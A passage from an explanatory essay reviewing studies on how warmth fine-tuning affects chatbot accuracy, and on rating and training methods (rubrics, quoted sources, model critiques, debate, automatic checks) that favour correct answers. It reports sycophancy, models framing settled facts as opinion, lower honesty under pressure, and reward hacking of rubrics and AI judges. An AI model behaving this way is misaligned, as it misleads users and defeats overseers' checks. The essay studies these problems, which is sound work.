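They then used supervised fine-tuning to make five models imitate the warm answers: Llama-8B and Llama-70B from Meta, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o itself. They measured warmth by using GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate how much more likely a text was to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said". By this measure, all five models became warmer. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' answers warmer than the original models'.

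The researchers tested accuracy with 500 trivia questions (from the TriviaQA test), 500 about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 500 from medical exams (MedQA) and 125 about conspiracy theories. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers against a key. On a sample of answers, GPT-4o agreed with one human marker 90% of the time and with another 86%, while the two people agreed with each other 96%.

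### How much accuracy fell

Warm models made more errors than the original models on every test. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between tests and between models, the average increase was 7.43 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test.

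The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, published some of the answers. When asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic, an original model said yes and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm version replied that there were "lots of differing opinions out there" and that some people had doubts. It presented a settled fact as a matter of opinion, and it wasn't agreeing with a mistaken user, because the user hadn't expressed any doubt.

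The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad (for example, "feeling down about everything lately") and shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the chatbot. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. Sycophancy explains only part of that gap, because warm models also made more mistakes when users stated no belief. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the gap was 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 with one, so the false belief accounted for about 3.4 points.

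The earlier version also gives results for each model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost after warmth training, averaged over the four tests.

| Model | Question alone | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
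| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

The effect of sadness varied widely between models. A user's sadness greatly increased the loss of accuracy for Qwen-32B and both Llama models but reduced it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to how a particular chatbot will respond to a sad user.

Users' sadness had little effect on the original models' accuracy. Llama-70B, for instance, answered 78.5% of plain questions correctly and 78.6% of those from sad users. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) reports that adding emotional wording to prompts changed accuracy by less than 2% in models without warmth training. Sadness increased errors substantially only in models that had been trained to be warmer.

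### From seven points to "30% less accurate"

Ibrahim and colleagues say in their summary that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. That is much more than the 7.43-point average increase, and more than the average increase on any of the four tests. The range describes the worse results for particular models in particular situations. The researchers tested each model in 18 situations, which combined different personal remarks with or without a false belief. Error rates rose by at least ten points in just over a third of the 90 combinations of model and situation, and nearly all of these involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The largest increase was 27.5 points, for Qwen-32B with a sad user who stated a false belief.

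The figure changed again in publicity for the study. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release says warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", and Neuroscience News' *“Warm” AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie* repeats the range. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say on the institute's website that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate".

A change in percentage points can be very different from a percentage change. If a chatbot's errors rise from 20 in 100 answers to 30, its error rate rises by ten percentage points. But it makes 50% more mistakes and gives 12.5% fewer correct answers, 70 instead of 80.

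For plain questions, the five models' average accuracy fell from about 81% to 75%, a relative drop of about 8%. Their mistakes rose by about 36%. The study reports a 60% increase because it averages the relative increases on the four tests, and a few extra mistakes are a large relative increase on a test where mistakes were rare. So "up to 30% less accurate" greatly exaggerates the typical loss of accuracy, and "10 to 30 per cent more mistakes" understates the typical increase in mistakes.

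### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions on many subjects and a set of mathematics problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B scored 8.6 points lower on the multiple-choice test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the training hadn't broadly weakened their safeguards.

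These results make a general loss of ability unlikely for the larger models. But choosing an option is different from writing an answer, so training could make a model's written answers worse without affecting its multiple-choice score.

Answer length explains little of the loss in accuracy. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still raised errors by 6.99 points.

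Refusals may explain a little more of the accuracy gap. The researchers left them out of the scores, except on conspiracy questions, where they counted a refusal as correct. The original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts, while the warm version refused 50. If the original mostly refused questions it would have got wrong, leaving them out raised its accuracy score on that test by a few points.

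In the most informative control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The change in error rate ranged from a rise of three points to a fall of 13. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. The style of the answers therefore affects accuracy, and fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't always reduce it.

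Cold training can also change accuracy, so it isn't a neutral baseline for judging warm training. On plain questions, cold training raised Llama-70B's accuracy by 7.1 points, while warm training lowered it by 4.8. Practice at giving direct answers may have helped the model, in which case comparing warm with cold overstates the harm from warmth. GPT-4o's cold version also trained at a lower learning rate, so each example changed the model less.

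Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may also have differed in more than warmth. They instructed GPT-4o to validate users' feelings and offer reassurance in the warm rewrites, and to deliver information efficiently in the cold ones. A model could learn from the warm examples to be vague or to avoid contradicting people, and either habit could cause errors even if a friendly tone alone did not.

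Telling a model to preserve content doesn't guarantee that it will. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes a test in which a model was told to rewrite advice in a different style but keep the verdict and stance. Only 36.5% of the answers stayed in the same persona category. Of those that started in the "Stoic" category, which the researchers associate with challenging the user, 38% moved to "Healer". GPT-4o may have followed its instructions better when rewriting ordinary chatbot answers, but Ibrahim and colleagues checked only 50 of the 3,667 warm rewrites, so they could have missed a tendency to soften claims.

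Finally, the researchers asked models to be warm in a hidden instruction instead of training them to be. Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when users stated a false belief, so warmth can reduce accuracy even without fine-tuning. But Llama-70B's accuracy rose by 4.4 points on plain questions and hardly changed when users stated a false belief.

### Fine-tuning without changing the tone

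The study did not include a version of each model fine-tuned on the original answers rather than GPT-4o's rewrites. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source, nearly ten times as many as in the first study, and trained three small models on either the original answers or warm rewrites. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

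| Model | Answers used in training | Trivia | Misconceptions | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | −2 | −9 | −2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Warm | −6 | −9 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | −5 | −9 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Warm | −9 | −6 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | Original | −14 | −3 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | Warm | −5 | −2 | −9 |

The average loss was 6.3 points with the original answers and 5.9 with the warm ones, so adding warmth did not increase the loss on average for these models and tests. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause of the loss is the mismatch between the long conversations in the training data and the mostly single questions in the tests, not warmth.

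That conclusion is too strong to explain the first study. If the conversations themselves were the problem, cold training should have reduced accuracy too, unless the more direct style made up for it. Shi and colleagues also used far more training data, which may have done more damage, and their models had only about 8 billion parameters. In the first study, the model of that size was the one that lost general ability, but it lost almost no accuracy on plain questions.

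The tests differed as well. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the medical and misconceptions tests, and for trivia they checked whether the answer matched the expected wording. The multiple-choice tests wouldn't detect a warm model that picked the right option but wrote evasive answers, like the one about the moon landings. They also didn't test these particular models with emotional users, who had caused most of the small Llama model's losses in accuracy in the first study.

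Researchers could settle the disagreement by fine-tuning the larger models on the original answers and repeating the first study's written tests, including those with sad users. If these models made as many mistakes as the warm ones, the extra training would be the cause. If they did as well as they had before fine-tuning, the warm models' mistakes would be due to warmth or something that came with it.

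Shi and colleagues also question how the first study measured warmth. They asked people to rate the empathy of different answers to the same question. When answers were compared in pairs, the first study's warmth measure matched people's ratings of which was more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with 80% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This doesn't undermine the main result, because empathy is only one part of warmth and Ibrahim and colleagues had also checked with human raters that the models had become warmer.

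### Training for warmth without losing accuracy

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues shows that a model can become somewhat warmer and still do almost as well on factual tests as before. They collected 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, had GPT-4o write warm answers, and trained the same three models on them. Accuracy on the trivia, misconceptions and medical tests fell by less than one point, averaged over the models.

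However, this training seems to have added less warmth than the first kind. On a mental-health test scored from 1 to 5 for empathy, the Llama model gained 0.14 points, compared with 0.81 when it had trained on warm conversations. The DeepSeek model gained 0.09, compared with 0.94, and the Qwen model became less empathetic. The warm versions improved more consistently on other measures of empathy. Practice on questions like those in the tests may also have raised accuracy enough to hide a loss caused by warmth. We can't tell, because no version was trained on the same questions with neutral answers.

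The warm models also became less honest under pressure, even though they did nearly as well on the factual tests. In a test called MASK, researchers ask a model a question neutrally, then put it in a situation that encourages a different answer. Honesty fell by 23 points for the Llama model, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. A test of knowledge could miss this problem, as with the shop assistant in Liang's experiment.

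Another version of the training data adapted the tone to the question: answers about mathematics were direct, medical answers were professional, corrections of mistaken users were firm, and only emotional support was warm. Models trained on these answers scored 7 to 29 points higher for honesty on MASK than those trained to be warm all the time. However, the Llama model lost 11 points on a programming test, and the adaptive models showed smaller and less consistent gains in empathy.

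A hidden instruction to be warm can have a similar effect. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the one from the first study, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. Some of the fall may come from the scoring, which can penalize correct answers that are worded differently. An instruction to be warm about emotional matters but direct about facts produced the highest trivia score of the eight instructions the researchers tried.

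This suggests that warmth and accuracy can go together if developers choose the training examples carefully and don't ask for maximum warmth everywhere. But in a preliminary experiment with a single training run, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a small Qwen model for empathy alone, and it became worse at recalling facts and less honest.

Neither team tested a model released in 2026, so we don't know whether making the latest chatbots warmer also makes them less accurate. OpenAI says it made GPT-5 friendlier without making it more sycophantic, but that claim doesn't cover factual errors.

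### Did people's ratings cause the trade-off?

Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, without using preference labels or a reward model, so their experiment can't show that lay raters caused the loss of accuracy. It is evidence that a developer can make a chatbot less accurate by changing its style directly.

The researchers suggest two possible explanations. One is that people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so models trained on human writing may have learned to associate warm language with avoiding contradiction. Training a model to use warmer language could then also make it less likely to contradict people.

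The other explanation is that raters rewarded warmth over correctness during earlier preference training. All five models had been trained as assistants before the experiment, so they could have learned then to put harmony ahead of honesty. The new training would have strengthened that tendency. ChatGPT, which wrote the original answers, and GPT-4o, which rewrote them, had also been trained partly on human ratings.

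Both explanations could be true, and we can't determine from the experiment how much each contributes. The evidence for the second is indirect. In Sharma's analysis, agreement predicted raters' choices better than friendliness did, so if ratings contributed, they may have done so mainly by rewarding agreement.

Researchers could test this by giving the same warmth training to a model that has learned from human writing but has never had preference training. If it lost as much accuracy as the preference-trained models, raters' preferences wouldn't be needed to explain the trade-off, and more accurate ratings alone might not prevent it.

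## Which changes to rating and training favour correct answers?

Non-experts judge answers more accurately when they can read quoted evidence, and often when they see two models argue opposite sides. Scoring accuracy and style separately probably helps less, because a pleasant tone can raise both scores. Automatic checks don't depend on raters, but they need a known answer to compare with, and most advice has no such answer.

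### Experts and written rubrics

The simplest way to catch more errors is to hire raters who know the subject, though a little knowledge may not be enough. For *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), two physicians and two medical students checked labels on images of battlefield medicine. Each physician called 69% of the labels correct, while the students called 93–94% correct. The students accepted 23 of the 30 labels that at least one physician had questioned. Some of those 30 may be correct, since the physicians were more often unsure about a label than certain it was wrong.

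It is hard to send every comparison to an expert because experts cost much more than crowdworkers. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports offering expert annotators $250 an hour, nearly nineteen times the $13.40 that crowdworkers earned in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), though the tasks differed.

A rubric lets an expert's knowledge be used to check more answers than the expert could check alone. The expert writes down what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, and another person or a language model checks answers against the list. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, works this way. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total it could earn. The invented criteria and points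 below show how this would work for the honey question.

| Criterion | Points | Plain answer | Warm answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says not to give honey before the age of one | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| Gives infant botulism as the reason | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains when a baby with a cough should see a doctor | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends giving the baby honey | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Score (out of 20 points) | | 75% | −50% |

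Answers get no credit here for sympathy or compliments. A lay rater could fill in the table, because it takes careful reading but no knowledge of botulism.

Language models do this checking about as consistently as doctors. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports agreement of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians on HealthBench criteria, on a scale where 1 is perfect and coin-tossing would give about 0.5 at best. Physicians reached only 0.728 with one another on a small part of the same data, according to *JHealthBench-L* (2026). *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports much higher agreement, at 0.930 between the automated grader and a majority of three physicians, and an average of 0.904 between individual physicians and their colleagues. The physicians agreed less about whether an answer had applied evidence properly, which takes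 more judgment than noticing whether it mentions a fact.

Developers can also train chatbots to score well on rubrics, but a chatbot may then learn to exploit whatever the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem and reports the same patterns, in a weaker form, with HealthBench. The researchers link the difference to HealthBench's larger share of criteria about things an answer should leave out (22.5%, compared with 8.6% in the rubrics made for the study). Such criteria matter in the honey table, where the warm answer would score zero without the last row, the same as an answer that never mentioned honey.

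### Evidence beside the answer

Giving lay raters something to check the answer against also raises the detection rate. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people in the United States hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with a chatbot's answer. The chatbot's answer came with links to sources, an explanation, both or neither. The table shows how often people agreed with the chatbot.

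| Chatbot's answer | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Correct, with an explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong, with an explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Adding links to sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept correct ones, which few other changes do. But people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, on questions the researchers had chosen because most people got them wrong in a pilot study. Most of the links led to accurate and relevant pages, and chatbots can't always provide such links.

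Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source link. When the chatbot was wrong and had supplied sources, people were right 37.0% of the time if they opened one and 24.2% if they didn't. Those who opened sources may already have been more careful.

When a wrong answer cited sources, people were less willing to agree with it but rated its justification higher. The average rating rose from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7 when the answer had no explanation. A developer who used such ratings for preference training could reward wrong answers for having links, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded links that didn't work.

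Raters who are shown quotations from sources don't have to click through to find them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid participants judged sentences written by Google's Gemini, with or without help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web. On the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least sure about, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for raters who saw its search results and exact quotations from the pages it found. These raters did better than unaided raters when the fact-checker's own verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

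However, raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two best answers likewise helped people only when the model was right. Raters who see only the evidence have to decide for themselves, without a verdict they might be tempted to copy.

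Practice may help as much as evidence does. By a later round of the study, Jain's unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Some of the improvement could have come from weaker raters dropping out.

### Critiques written by a model

A model can also list an answer's faults for the rater. In an early test reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters found faults in 54% of a model's answers without help and in 78% when they could read a model's critiques. Their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Most of the extra faults were minor, and criticisms of accuracy rose only modestly.

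In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models to criticise code. These critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, and most of that data wasn't code.

However, the critics also invented bugs. A false criticism could make a rater reject a correct answer, for instance by calling the warning about honey outdated. Critiques should therefore be measured as raters are, by the share of wrong answers they expose and the share of correct answers they discredit. A fall in average ratings is useful only if ratings fall more for wrong answers than for correct ones. Contractors working with the critics caught about as many bugs as the critics did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so it seems worth keeping a person involved.

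### Two models argue, a non-expert decides

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and respond to each other's criticism over several rounds, then a non-expert judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time.

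The table shows how often human judges were right. Their accuracy rose most when the debaters could quote from a story the judges couldn't read, but giving debaters extra information didn't always raise it much.

| Study | What gave the debaters an advantage | Judges without help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Full text of a story, with verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
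| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Reference sources about COVID-19 | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Greater general ability only | 41% (51% in the adviser group) | 49% | 58% |

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Software marked each quotation that matched the story, and judges knew to trust only those. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

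The benefit of debate also depends on the debaters' skill. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which also used stories that the judges couldn't see, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% after hearing one human adviser. When AI models took the place of the people, debate had no advantage (78%, against 80% with one adviser).

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate in a setting closer to ordinary advice. Its 68 judges, half of whom began with sceptical views about COVID-19, assessed claims about the disease. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both sceptics and non-sceptics. Non-sceptics switched from a correct initial judgment to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of sessions with debate. But a session took about 11 minutes,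 while Hosking's crowdworkers typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers.

The newest study in the table is less encouraging than its title suggests. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose obscure scientific topics and ensured that about half the judges started with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant gain. But judges who forgot their first opinion and guessed would have been right half the time, a gain of nearly nine of those 16 points. Judging from the percentages, the group was also only about 90 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. A simple vote among judges did better, at 62.5%.

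Jain's team tried a very short debate, in which raters saw one argument for calling a sentence accurate and one against. The debate didn't mislead them, but they were no more accurate than unaided raters.

Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser's arguments were selected for persuasiveness, but more accurate when both debaters' arguments were selected this way. Ordinary preference training resembles the single-adviser case if it rewards a chatbot for persuading raters and nobody argues back.

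### Separate scores for accuracy and style

If raters score accuracy separately from style, a developer could in theory reward accuracy without also rewarding an appealing style. The HelpSteer datasets partly separate the two by giving each answer five scores.

But the separate scores aren't always independent. *HelpSteer2* reports a correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness, up from 0.853 in the first dataset, so helpfulness scores account for about 89% of the variation in correctness scores. The annotators may have cared about correctness and marked wrong answers down on both scales, or they may have formed one overall impression and recorded it twice. Only a comparison with independently checked facts could distinguish these explanations. Length had little influence on helpfulness scores, whose correlation with verbosity was only 0.06.

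Scoring correctness and helpfulness separately can't remove a halo effect if an answer's tone influences the correctness score. Suppose a rater who has never heard of botulism gives the plain honey answer 3 out of 4 for both correctness and helpfulness, and the warm answer 3.5 for both. The warm answer still leads by half a point if only the correctness score is used. Hosking's crowdworkers also let another quality affect their accuracy ratings when they marked irrelevant outputs as less factual.

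Using different raters for each quality would stop one person's style score from influencing their correctness score. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who also checked for specific errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors. One task can therefore affect another, though here the effect may have been useful because it made people pay more attention to mistakes. A separate accuracy rater would still read the warm wording, unless they saw only the answer's claims, such as "honey is safe for an eight-month-old", without the compliments around them. Jain's raters came close to this by judging one sentence at a time, but the experiment didn't test whether that reduced the influence of tone.

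Scoring each quality separately matters even more with AI judges than with people. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), scores for a text's coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.315 when people gave them, but 0.979 when GPT-4 gave both in response to one prompt. Requesting each score separately keeps one from influencing the next. The HealthBench grading in *Does the Citation Matter?* used one request per criterion.

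### Rewards that don't depend on impressions

For some questions, developers can skip ratings and reward a chatbot when its final answer matches a stored one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compared this with two other ways to train a Gemini model on mathematics. In one, a weaker model judged the solutions; in the other, it also received objections from a critic trying to win the argument.

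| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker AI judge | 72.6% |
| Weaker AI judge, after a critic's objections | 74.7% |
| Automatic check of the final answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed nearly half the gap between the judge and the automatic check. More importantly, it kept accuracy from falling later. With the judge alone, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy declined. The critic had a similar problem at first, winning almost every argument by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They used AI judges and mathematics problems, and nobody has shown the same effect with lay raters and medical advice.

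Automatic checks can't cover most advice because they need a question with a short, settled answer. A developer could ask the chatbot whether a baby under one can eat honey and reward "no". But a parent is more likely to describe a bad night and ask what might help, and dozens of replies could be good. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and value judgments among the tasks without an answer key. Checking only the final answer also misses errors in the rest of the reply, so a chatbot could say "no", add that a tiny taste won't hurt, and still pass.

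*HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) describes a medical model that combines automatic checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones. Developers can combine accuracy and tone in a similar way. Suppose the reward is an accuracy score of 0 or 1, plus 0.3 if the answer is warm. As in the earlier honey calculations, β is 0.1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give any of the four answers.

| Answer | Reward if the checker catches errors | How often the trained model gives it | Reward if the checker misses them | How often the trained model gives it |
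|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 1.0 | 5% | 1.0 | 2% |
| Warm, correct | 1.3 | 95% | 1.3 | 48% |
| Plain, wrong | 0 | under 1% | 1.0 | 2% |
| Warm, wrong | 0.3 | under 1% | 1.3 | 48% |

Rewarding a chatbot for both warmth and correctness makes it warm and correct if the checker is good at catching errors, so developers don't have to choose cold answers to get accurate ones. When the checker misses an error, the bonus for warmth doesn't help separate true answers from false ones. Shi's experiments also suggest that warmth and accuracy can coexist, since careful examples kept a warm model's factual scores nearly intact.

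Giving less weight to thumbs-up ratings would reduce the reward for flattery, but it would also discard useful complaints. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't show how large the benefit would be. Users could also be less satisfied, since people rated agreeable advisers higher in Cheng's experiments and many complained when GPT-5 replaced the more flattering GPT-4o. But satisfaction doesn't always fall much. In Liang's shop experiment, customers were about as satisfied with the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes as with the one trained on immediate satisfaction, even before they learned what they had bought.

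### Where each remedy would catch the honey error

A paediatrician would reject the warm answer on reading it, before it became a preference label. Most comparisons will never reach a paediatrician, so quoted evidence matters more for lay raters, and it has to address the specific error. The warm answer could link to the NHS page on coughs, which does mention hot lemon and honey, and a rater who skimmed the page might feel reassured. A sentence saying that babies under one shouldn't have honey would show that the answer is wrong. A critic or an opposing debater could supply that sentence, provided it had this information and the rater could verify the quotation.

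A small increase in the share of raters who notice an error could have a large effect. In the earlier calculation, if 15% of raters notice the error, the correct answer wins 47.5% of comparisons and the trained chatbot gives it 27% of the time. If 25% notice, the correct answer wins 52.5% of comparisons and the chatbot gives it 73% of the time. Kim's participants improved by about ten points on wrong answers when they had sources but no explanation, although the tasks are too different to assume the same gain here.

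Separate scales would not help a rater who had never heard of infant botulism spot the error. A rubric would catch it later, when the developer scores the chatbot's answers during training, but only if a physician had written a criterion about honey. An automatic check would catch it at the same stage if the question were yes-or-no. Bharadwaj's correction, which taught reward models to stop favouring flattery, could reduce the warm answer's advantage, as could a style adjustment like Chatbot Arena's, but neither would detect the error.

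After release, almost nothing would catch a chatbot's wrong answer that honey is safe for a baby. A compulsory fact-checking button like the one Liao and Sundar tested might catch it, if the parent pressed the button before feeding the baby honey. But some people check a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot again, as Yazan and colleagues found among participants who trusted chatbots most. Waiting for the outcome before collecting a rating worked in the shopping case, but it wouldn't help here because most babies who eat honey stay well, so most of the delayed ratings would still be a thumbs-up.
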